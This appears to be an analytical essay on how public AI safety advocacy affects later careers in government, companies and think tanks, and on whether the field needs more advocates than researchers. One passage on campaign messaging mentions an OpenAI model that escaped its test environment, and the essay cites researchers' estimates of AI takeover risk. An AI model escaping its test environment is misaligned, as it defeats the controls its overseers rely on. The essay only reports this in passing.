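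Nobody appears to have surveyed hiring managers about AI advocacy, so the table below is a judgement based on employers' rules and on the cases described later.

| What happens | Who probably cares most | Who probably cares less |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the applicant's old posts | Congressional offices, and agencies of either party when they fill political jobs | Universities |
| Someone links the applicant to an unpopular funder or group | Agencies whose leaders dislike that funder | Think tanks with the same funder |
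| Colleagues stop seeing the applicant as neutral | Civil services, and government bodies that test AI models | Think tanks with an open viewpoint |
| The applicant acquires a party label | Offices and agencies run by the other party | AI companies |
| The applicant gets drawn into a legal dispute | AI companies, and agencies that require security clearances | Campaign groups |

Political employers read old posts because their opponents will read them too. In 2023, for example, British officials withdrew an invitation to Dan Kaszeta, a chemical weapons specialist, to speak at a government conference, telling him they had found criticism of the government on his social media. The government later apologised.

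Links to a funder are harder to control. A researcher who has never met anyone at Coefficient Giving may still work in a laboratory that took its money.

Neutrality matters most to employers who have to serve people on every side. The British Civil Service Code requires officials to serve governments of any party equally well. A former campaigner can join, but colleagues may wonder whether their briefings on AI safety favour the cause they campaigned for. Neutrality also matters for government testers, because AI companies have to trust them with models nobody else has seen.

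A known party affiliation has become riskier for senior US officials. US law forbids agencies from considering party affiliation when they fill career jobs, but not political ones. In June 2026, however, President Trump signed an order that lets agencies fire some 8,000 high-ranking civil servants for any reason, according to *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (Hsu, 2026). The order also covers epidemiologists and other federal scientists, as *White House reclassifies federal epidemiologists and other scientists* (Vergano, 2026) reported. Junior staff mostly keep their protections, so the order matters less to someone seeking a first government job than to someone hoping to run an AI office.

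Some kinds of legal trouble matter much more than others. The US government's security clearance form asks about arrests in the past seven years, so the protesters arrested outside Anthropic's headquarters would have to list theirs. The form also asks whether applicants have been a party to a civil case, which doesn't include being subpoenaed as a witness.

### Experiments on scientists who advocate

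The best experiments on whether advocacy reduces people's credibility involve scientists in other fields. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,235 American adults to read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. One post only described a research finding. The others went further, and the last two each urged a specific policy, either limiting carbon dioxide from power plants or building more nuclear plants.

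Readers found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions of the post, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group didn't differ significantly between the versions. But with about 206 people reading each version, the experiment would often have missed a drop smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

The two policy posts were equally specific, so asking for a particular policy can't have caused the damage. Readers seem to have reacted to the policy itself. An AI researcher may therefore lose nothing by asking for safety tests but could lose something by asking for a ban on superintelligence, depending on what the audience already thinks of a ban.

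Endorsing a candidate did much more harm. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. In a summer 2021 experiment, Floyd Zhang had 4,260 Americans read about either the endorsement or the journal's new design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement sharply reduced trust in *Nature*, lowered trust in scientists in general, and cut requests for the journal's articles on COVID-19 vaccines by more than a third. Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and the endorsement didn't seem to change anyone's opinion of either candidate.

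Staff at AI super PACs are closer to *Nature*'s position than to the climate scientist's, because they work to help one candidate beat another. Someone who has worked on a race like Alex Bores's will probably face more suspicion from the other party than someone who has lobbied for a bill.

The public seems fairly relaxed about scientists who advocate. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale. About 52% thought scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and only 23% thought they should not actively advocate for specific policies. Answers to such general questions may not predict how people react when scientists advocate for a policy they dislike.

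### Why public trust is a poor guide to hiring

All three studies measured public opinion, but hiring managers have different concerns. Readers in an experiment judge whether a scientist is honest and competent. A chief of staff in Congress may be sure that an applicant is both and still worry that one of the applicant's posts would embarrass the member during an election.

Hiring also gives a lot of power to the person who objects most. Advocacy can leave a candidate's average credibility unchanged while making a few people strongly opposed. If ten people must approve an appointment, and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting to the candidate's past advocacy, there is a 40% chance that at least one objects. Senior government jobs often need approval from many people, so a stance that hardly affects public opinion could still end an application.

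*Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015), by Karen Gift and Thomas Gift, comes closer to measuring what employers do. They sent 1,200 résumés to employers in two American counties, one very conservative and one very liberal. Some résumés showed experience with one of the parties. Applicants from the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than applicants with no party connection, while those from the popular party did not get significantly more. A political label could therefore put off some employers without making others more likely to reply.

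Those vacancies, though, were for jobs unrelated to politics. An AI policy employer may want someone who has argued about AI in public, and may give less weight to the posts of a candidate it already knows.

### The Horizon fellows and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Washington, had current and former fellows working at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Both committees were involved in writing AI rules. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows.

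The critics' main objection was that a foundation with strong opinions on AI shouldn't be paying people to help write the rules, even if each fellow was competent and honest. Supporters could reply that Congress has long used outside fellows because it can't afford enough technical experts. That reply is more convincing when everyone in the office knows who pays the fellow.

The stories mostly criticised the programme, but they gave anyone with Horizon on their CV something to explain. No fellow appears to have publicly lost a placement because of the stories, and Horizon placed new groups in 2024 and 2025.

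Speaking against the network could also be risky. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another article on the movement's influence in Washington, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought that constant repetition was pushing policymakers to focus on existential risk without enough evidence. The researcher would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing funding.

In autumn 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the much broader accusation that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

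Sacks also cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The gap is weak evidence of propaganda, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. He added that rich people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy replied that it supported thoughtful, nonpartisan work and saw enormous potential in AI.

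Weiss-Blatt is right that funding is concentrated, but that concentration makes links to a funder a poor way to judge individuals. Coefficient supplies most of the field's money, so flagging everyone linked to it would flag a large share of the people who know the subject best, including some who disagree with the foundation.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI sent legal demands to Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticised the company. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI asked for their communications with two of its biggest opponents, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for California's SB 53. Jason Kwon of OpenAI justified the demand to Encode by pointing to a brief Encode had filed in support of Musk's lawsuit.

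A court might well find it relevant if a rival had secretly paid for a campaign against OpenAI. It is less clear why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state transparency bill to defend itself against Musk.

Nathan Calvin, then Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena at home during dinner. The episode doesn't seem to have hurt his career in advocacy. A year later he was Encode's chief strategy officer and was still criticising AI companies in public.

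The damage may have been greater for people who never appeared in the news. A legislative aide who knows that a company has demanded an advocacy group's messages has a reason to phone instead of writing, or to stop replying. Small groups also have to pay lawyers. Tyler Johnston, whose Midas Project also received a subpoena, said insurers then refused to cover the group.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that the subpoenas didn't seem great, and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. OpenAI kept him on, and in early 2026 it made him its chief futurist after disbanding the team he had led. Outsiders can't tell whether the new role was a promotion, a way of moving him aside or part of an unrelated reorganisation.

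### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. By late September his posts criticising Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, had 173 million views. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Jan Leike's similar criticism of OpenAI had drawn 6.1 million views in 2024. Lichtenberg thought the main difference was timing, because the public had turned against data centres since then.

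Coxon had less to lose than some people who leave AI companies, but he did give up equity. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him while they still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Researchers at a company whose leader responds this way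 can probably voice similar fears safely, but his response is weaker evidence of what would happen if they accused their managers of lying.

Opponents quickly tried to discredit Coxon. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a committed believer in AI doom before he joined either company, and had chosen his moment with help from an organised network. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was technically able and that his fears seemed heartfelt.

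Jacob Coxon had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said DEY., a public relations firm with many prominent AI safety clients, was booking his interviews. If the sources were right, he could have avoided that story by naming the firm at the start. The accusation has no bearing on whether AI companies are being reckless, but it could matter to an employer who wants to know how candid he is.

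The attacks soon spread to people who had nothing to do with the resignation. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. METR became a target too, probably because of an essay in which Amodei called for a way to pace AI development.

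Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups. He campaigns against several of these groups and chose accounts that were already promoting the message, so this finding needs some care. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry connection, and by a few on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. Model Republic found that some influencers had probably taken money to share such attacks, so the number of hostile posts is a bad measure of how many people hold a grudge.

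The administration openly joined the attacks on effective altruism. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials were presenting effective altruists as the enemy. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) described attacks by several of the administration's leading figures within one week. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), critics said the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

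Effective altruism faces hostility from the left as well as the right. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complained about. An applicant with ties to the movement can't assume that a Democratic office will welcome them.

Concern about AI risk is less partisan than the label. Within about two days of Coxon's posts, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Someone who wants to work for a Republican might do well in a sympathetic senator's office but have no chance at the White House.

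### The Foundation for Freedom Online's report

On 21 September 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. The group argues that AI safety, like the fight against disinformation before it, is becoming a field in which supposedly neutral experts gain power over what people can read. In its account, AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors pay journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

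The report's most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya, who advised an OpenAI programme on public participation in AI rules. In 2021 he wrote to Facebook's Oversight Board about what to do with Donald Trump's account. The foundation calls this lobbying for censorship and lists Ovadya's suggestions, including a seven-day delay on posts and comprehension questions for some readers. Ovadya had offered them as alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account. Facebook had already suspended Trump, so several of these measures would have let him say more than he could at the time. People who object to any restriction would still dislike them. Few readers of a summary will look up the original.

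The foundation also attacks METR's chief executive for supporting open borders, and METR for working with the RAND Corporation, because RAND gets more than half its funding from the US government. Opinions on immigration don't affect whether a test of an AI model is accurate, but they can make the Republican officials who would have to act on the result trust the evaluator less. A link to RAND, though, would help an applicant at most defence agencies.

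Behind the report is a fair concern that whoever decides what counts as a "safe" answer from a chatbot will influence what millions of people read. People who have worked on both disinformation and AI safety can expect employers to ask about this. The question will be easier to answer if they can explain how stopping a model from helping to make a weapon differs from stopping it from expressing a political opinion.

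### Appointments that fell through

The clearest reversal in AI concerned Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked him to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced AI models. Accounts differ on what happened next. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had changed its plans while Burns was still completing the hiring process. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that he held the job for four days.

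The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. None of these accounts cites Burns's public statements as a reason. His case shows how much an employer's name can matter, but it is only indirect evidence about the effects of advocacy. An Anthropic engineer who had said little publicly might have been treated the same way, and an outspoken critic of the company might have had an easier time.

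Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the first Trump administration, but that evidently didn't make his job secure. He resigned in July after about three months, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

Two cases from outside AI show how a person's associations can affect an appointment. Jen Easterly ran the federal cybersecurity agency under Biden. In July 2025 the US Army cancelled her appointment to a teaching post at West Point about a day after the activist Laura Loomer attacked it online. In May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman to lead NASA, citing a review of "prior associations". He nominated Isaacman again that November, which suggests that even an objection that seems final may be dropped when the people in power reconcile.

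Some appointments go ahead despite the same kind of attack. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected hiring of Paul Christiano. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher with ties to effective altruism, had publicly put the chance of AI takeover at 10% to 20%. The Commerce Department named him head of AI safety at its new institute the following month. In December 2024 people on the right attacked Sriram Krishnan over his posts in favour of more skilled immigration. He still became a White House adviser on AI, and in June 2026 Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that he was only then planning to leave.

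The officials hiring Christiano and Krishnan supported them. Burns seems to have had similar support only until the White House took an interest.

### People whose public writing got them hired

Dean Ball started his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, in 2024, where he criticised California's SB 1047. The newsletter let officials see how he thought about dozens of questions before they met him. In April 2025 he joined the White House as a senior adviser on AI and helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan. He left that August for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

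Ball had also worked at think tanks, and his scepticism about heavy regulation suited the administration that hired him. His career is good evidence that writing in public can lead to a government job, but not that writing in favour of strict rules would have led to one in 2025.

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that the world must slow down the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the Conservative government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. His warning matched what ministers were starting to think, and his experience as an investor made it hard to dismiss him as hostile to technology.

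AI companies also hire people who have criticised their rivals. Anthropic hired Jan Leike less than two weeks after he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was among the best-known alignment researchers, so a junior engineer who wrote the same post might have waited longer for an offer.

Universities seem the most tolerant of public advocacy. Helen Toner voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 and later publicly explained why. In 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she already worked, made her its interim executive director.

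Before these people became well known for their opinions, they already had expertise or contacts that employers wanted. Their public statements may have helped employers find them without being the reason they were hired.

### Refusals that nobody hears about

Public cases give a misleading picture of the risk because most refusals leave no trace. An office that dislikes an applicant's posts doesn't reply. The applicant may blame a weak cover letter, and even if they guess the real reason, they have little to gain from announcing the rejection. Kaszeta could describe what happened to him only because officials put it in writing. Burns's case became news because he had already been chosen for an important job.

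Successful moves are much easier to see than failed ones. Ball's appointment was public from the start, and he could list it on his website. A count of known cases would so far as this goes make advocacy look safer than it is. But reporters are more interested in someone who loses a job over an ideology than in someone whose employer never brought it up, which biases the count the other way.

People also limit themselves in ways that leave no record. Some delete an essay before applying for a government job, some never apply, and others never publish the essay. If many of them overestimate how much public advocacy hurts a later career, their caution could do more harm than the actual career damage.

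Donors in AI safety have also penalised people for public statements, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did with John Wentworth. Someone who plans to stay in the field should think about how both its funders and the White House will react.

### Whether to work in government first

80,000 Hours recommends working in government before advocacy, partly because moving from advocacy into government is usually harder than the reverse. Some well-known careers fit this advice. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart both served in Congress before they led Public First's super PACs, and Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute under Biden before joining Anthropic in 2025.

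Hogarth and Ball went the other way, but neither came from a campaign group. Hogarth was an investor, and Ball was a think tank researcher with a newsletter. No former organiser from a group like PauseAI appears to have taken a prominent government job on AI, though these groups are young and small, so few people could have done so.

Counting moves in each direction can't settle the question either, because Congress employs more than 10,000 aides and AI advocacy groups employ a few hundred people at most. Even if both moves were equally difficult, far more people could move from Congress to advocacy than the reverse. A fair comparison would need the share of applicants who succeed in each direction, which nobody has published.

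There are still good reasons to believe the advice. An advocacy group benefits directly from a former aide's inside knowledge, while a government office benefits less from hiring a former advocate and takes on some political risk. Many government jobs also require a security clearance or a reputation for impartiality, which campaign groups generally don't.

People who move from government into advocacy also face delays. For a year after they leave, senior Senate aides may not lobby anyone in the Senate, and senior House aides may not lobby their old office or committee. An advocacy group might have them work on writing and strategy during that year. If their party loses power, political appointees are left with a partisan label and unable to return to government for at least four years.

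Moving from advocacy into research looks easier than moving into policy, at least within the AI risk field. Thomas Larsen helped found the Center for AI Policy and later joined the AI Futures Project, where he co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. His new employer was comfortable with public alarm about AI, but a physics department or a statistical agency might have judged his advocacy differently.

The order of jobs matters most to people who want to work for the government and can wait to do advocacy. Working in a legislator's office for two years first would probably do little harm to their later advocacy, but some offices might not hire them if they had spent that time as the public face of a campaign. The order matters much less to people who want to stay in nonprofits. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may also decide that they can't spend two of those years preparing.

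### What lowers the risk

Precise statements are easier to defend years later. Coxon's posts accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, and that he was worried pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. His statement to Mills would have attracted fewer readers, but opponents would have found it much harder to use against him. Writers can protect themselves by separating what they have seen from what they predict, and by giving a probability where they have one.

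Tone matters because people quote sentences out of context. A post that criticises a company's decision will usually look better years later than one that calls its chief executive evil. It also leaves open the possibility of working with that company's staff, many of whom may privately agree. Deleting an old post seldom helps, since archives may hold a copy and the deletion can look like concealment, so it is safer to add a short note explaining what has changed.

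Working with both parties gives an advocate references on each side. 80,000 Hours mentions two bipartisan bills in Congress, one to require testing of new frontier models and one to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. Someone who has worked on either bill can name Republican and Democratic offices that found their work useful, which answers a charge of partisanship better than claiming to be neutral.

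A bipartisan appearance can also backfire if people think it hides something. Humans First, a campaign for AI regulation aimed partly at conservatives, recruited supporters such as Steve Bannon. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that the campaign grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early money from Open Philanthropy. Amy Kremer, a conservative campaigner who had worked with the group, said the partnership failed because left and right "operate in completely different ways". The Dossier's much harsher *Astroturf and EA Dollars* named the two people who had incorporated Humans First and accused them of disguising an effective altruist project as a grassroots movement.

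The Dossier would probably have attacked the group whatever it disclosed, but its accusation of disguise depended on the group's failure to announce its origins. Advocates can make that accusation harder to support by listing their past and present funders on a personal website, along with any public relations firm that works for them. They should keep the list up to date after they change jobs, because a reporter or vetting officer will probably compare it with the grant databases.

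## Whether more people should do this work instead of research

Public advocacy can rule out some government jobs, so people considering it may want to know how badly the field needs them. Several people in AI safety argue that the field needs advocates more than it needs researchers. They say researchers have already worked out many useful rules for AI companies, but too few people are trying to get governments to adopt them.

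### Counting advocates and researchers

People usually cite an estimate by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. In his 2025 Effective Altruism Forum series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers in AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Green-Lowe went through the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted people mainly by job title. He counted a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff by what their organisation did. He left out technical researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and anyone who seemed to want AI companies left alone.

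Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates depends on whom he counted. He excluded his own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded Epoch AI's 22 staff, and counting them as researchers would raise it to about 4. Job titles also don't show the advocacy that researchers do, such as briefing an official on a paper. When Green-Lowe assumed that every researcher spends a tenth of their time on advocacy and does it half as well as a professional, he still found nearly three researchers per advocate. Outsiders can't easily check how he classified people because he didn't publish the list of names.

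Green-Lowe's count, which nobody appears to have repeated, also predates the election money of 2026 and the new campaign groups that started hiring that year. Research has grown too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of hiring needs, expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships during the year, and its rough guess is that policy and governance fellowships train a few hundred.

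Dickens's landscape review for Rethink Priorities also found policy advocacy and communication neglected. According to its summary, spending on getting safety ideas adopted is less than 10% of spending on research, based on quick estimates. But Dickens chose to study advocacy partly because he already thought it neglected, and he says he made no serious attempt to measure how much work goes into each. Both he and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the essay by the head of CeSIA, cite Green-Lowe's ratio, so the three count as only one source on staffing.

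### The survey of AI safety leaders

A survey from February 2026 provides separate evidence, though of opinion rather than numbers. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders who work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed attendees before the 2026 summit, and 59 of them agreed to share their answers publicly.

One survey question listed 14 kinds of work and asked people to choose up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, along with policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the US. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by only 15% of the 58 respondents, or about nine people.

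The question was about extra resources, so someone could reasonably have left out technical research if they thought it mattered most but already had enough money.

Critics on the forum where the results appeared objected to how the organisers had obtained them. One wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos by its central figures, polled them, and then presented the result as the view of "leaders and key thinkers". This critic guessed that those ideas represent about 30% of thinking in the field. Another doubted that everyone at such a large meeting was a leader, and asked whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus.

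The organiser who replied accepted the point about selection, since the event was about existential risk. But they said that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though the full data on this weren't available.

The reading list is a bigger problem for a different result. Several popular memos had urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. For the advocacy result, the more serious problem is who the respondents were. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and people that worried will naturally want more people raising the alarm.

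### Whether one more advocate would help

The small number of advocates doesn't show that another one would achieve much. There may be few of them because there is little need for their work.

Green-Lowe addresses the value of an extra person by comparing governance researchers to surveyors on a building site and advocates to the builders. A surveyor is worth paying on a site with 1,000 builders, because the surveyor helps all of them work a little better, but would be wasted on a site with two. He describes the value of the whole effort as roughly the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy.

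If quality and power each grow in proportion to the number of people working on them, their product is largest when the two groups are equal. Moving from Green-Lowe's ratio to an even split would raise the product by almost half. The CeSIA essay suggests an even split, or perhaps three advocates for every researcher, but three to one would raise the product by only about 11% over Green-Lowe's ratio. The assumption of proportional growth is doubtful, though. A model law written two years ago may still be usable, which favours hiring advocates now, while the tenth lobbyist to visit an office probably adds less than the first.

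Reports from meetings are better evidence. Green-Lowe wrote that in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, the director of a representative's local office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. The head of CeSIA estimates that at least a third of the policymakers they have met at international forums didn't know that serious people consider AI a catastrophic risk. An extra advocate could tell such people something new, but it is much less certain that they would act on it. Both writers also ran groups that need donors to believe in this work.

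Advocacy could do a lot of good if the risk from AI is large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does today, and at 19% under a strong international agreement that slows development. Those figures estimate how much political will could reduce the risk, but they don't measure how much political will one more advocate would create.

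### What messages about AI risk change

Experiments show that messages about AI risk can change opinions, at least briefly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

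A live argument seems to have more effect on people who are new to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a March 2026 talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, one of the paper's two authors, after which the host put counterarguments to him. Among 89 people who answered the same questions before and after, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by six percentage points, and 54 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this overstates the change because the survey used wide answer bands.

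Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. There was no comparison group, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They gave their second answers the same evening, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

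Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything they have experienced. Two of its authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which favoured talking about everyday harms before the study.

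Campaigners may be able to use both kinds of message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. The account that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ended with catastrophe. This is useful to a speechwriter, but people who like a message may not act on it.

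*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictional politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, and others read nothing. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene from 64% by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Overall, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

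Changing someone's attitude may not be the best way to get them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 people talked to chatbots and could then sign real petitions or give money. The effects on attitudes were not correlated with the effects on behaviour.

Persuasion can also look much stronger in a survey than in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single conversation with a chatbot moved people's views on universal basic income by about 0.56 standard deviations. When the researchers added the same kind of persuasion to people's chatbot use over eight weeks, they estimated a change of 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

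The two chatbot studies were not about warnings of AI catastrophe, and a person the listener trusts may have more influence than a chatbot. Still, campaigners should expect a message to have far less effect than a survey experiment suggests. Donors who judge videos by viewer-minutes per dollar have even less evidence of what viewers did afterwards than a survey experiment would give them.

### What voters already think

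Most of the public already agrees with advocates of regulation. The figures below come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center and from the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* and *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the second of which surveyed 1,007 likely US voters in June.

| Pollster | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% |
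| AI Policy Institute | Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed | 84% |
| AI Policy Institute | They support oversight of AI, depending on the wording | 59% to 78% |
| AI Policy Institute, states with competitive Senate races | They prefer guardrails, against 6% who want no regulation | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% |

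The first two results probably overstate support, because people tend to agree with pollsters' statements and an off switch seems to have no downside. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* tested support against a possible downside. In April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and a survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier had found much the same. *UK Compass*, a survey of 2,774 adults, suggests that views in Britain are similar.

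With support this high, convincing one more voter that AI needs rules achieves little. Most voters care more about other things. In 2025, only about 1% of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, according to the CeSIA essay. Trippenbach and colleagues describe surveys in five countries where people also ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. AI became much more prominent during the 2026 campaign, but legislators can still ignore voters who want an off switch if those voters choose candidates based on food prices.

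Extra advocacy could make voters care more, or help legislators turn a vague wish for guardrails into specific legislation, such as audit requirements. It might also protect existing support from industry advertising. The polls are therefore a stronger reason to hire organisers and lobbyists than to hire people to persuade the public that AI is dangerous.

### The case against more advocacy

One objection is that advocacy can make the danger worse. Dickens believes some of it already has, by telling people how important AI would be and so encouraging them to build it. He thinks advocates can avoid this by stressing AI's dangers instead of its power. The CeSIA essay discusses researcher Richard Ngo's related argument that alarm without a concrete proposal can lead people to join the race to build AI, as OpenAI's founders did. The essay replies that advocates now have plenty of specific requests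 to make.

Dickens still favours more advocacy, partly because his earlier research found that peaceful protests increased public support. But he admits that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, objects instead that hasty laws could lock in bad rules. The head of CeSIA answers that if the chance of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law. This will persuade only people who accept roughly those odds, and most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave far lower ones. Dickens adds that legislators can amend a law. His brief look at history suggested that weak rules usually lead to stronger ones, though he found examples of the opposite.

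More advocates could also divide the parties. The CeSIA essay replies that AI policy is already partisan, but the polls suggest there is still much bipartisan agreement to lose. Democrats and Republicans differ by only 5 points on the off switch, compared with 24 points on whether the government has done too little. If many new campaigners joined, mostly from one party, the gap on the off switch could widen toward 24 points.

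The quality of what advocates say also matters. At Harvard, the newcomers changed their minds most. They may have been catching up with arguments the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot the weak ones. Some people in AI safety dislike public campaigning because they think it rewards simple claims and makes debate cruder. They also say governments already know about the problem, which is hard to reconcile with what Green-Lowe heard in Congress.

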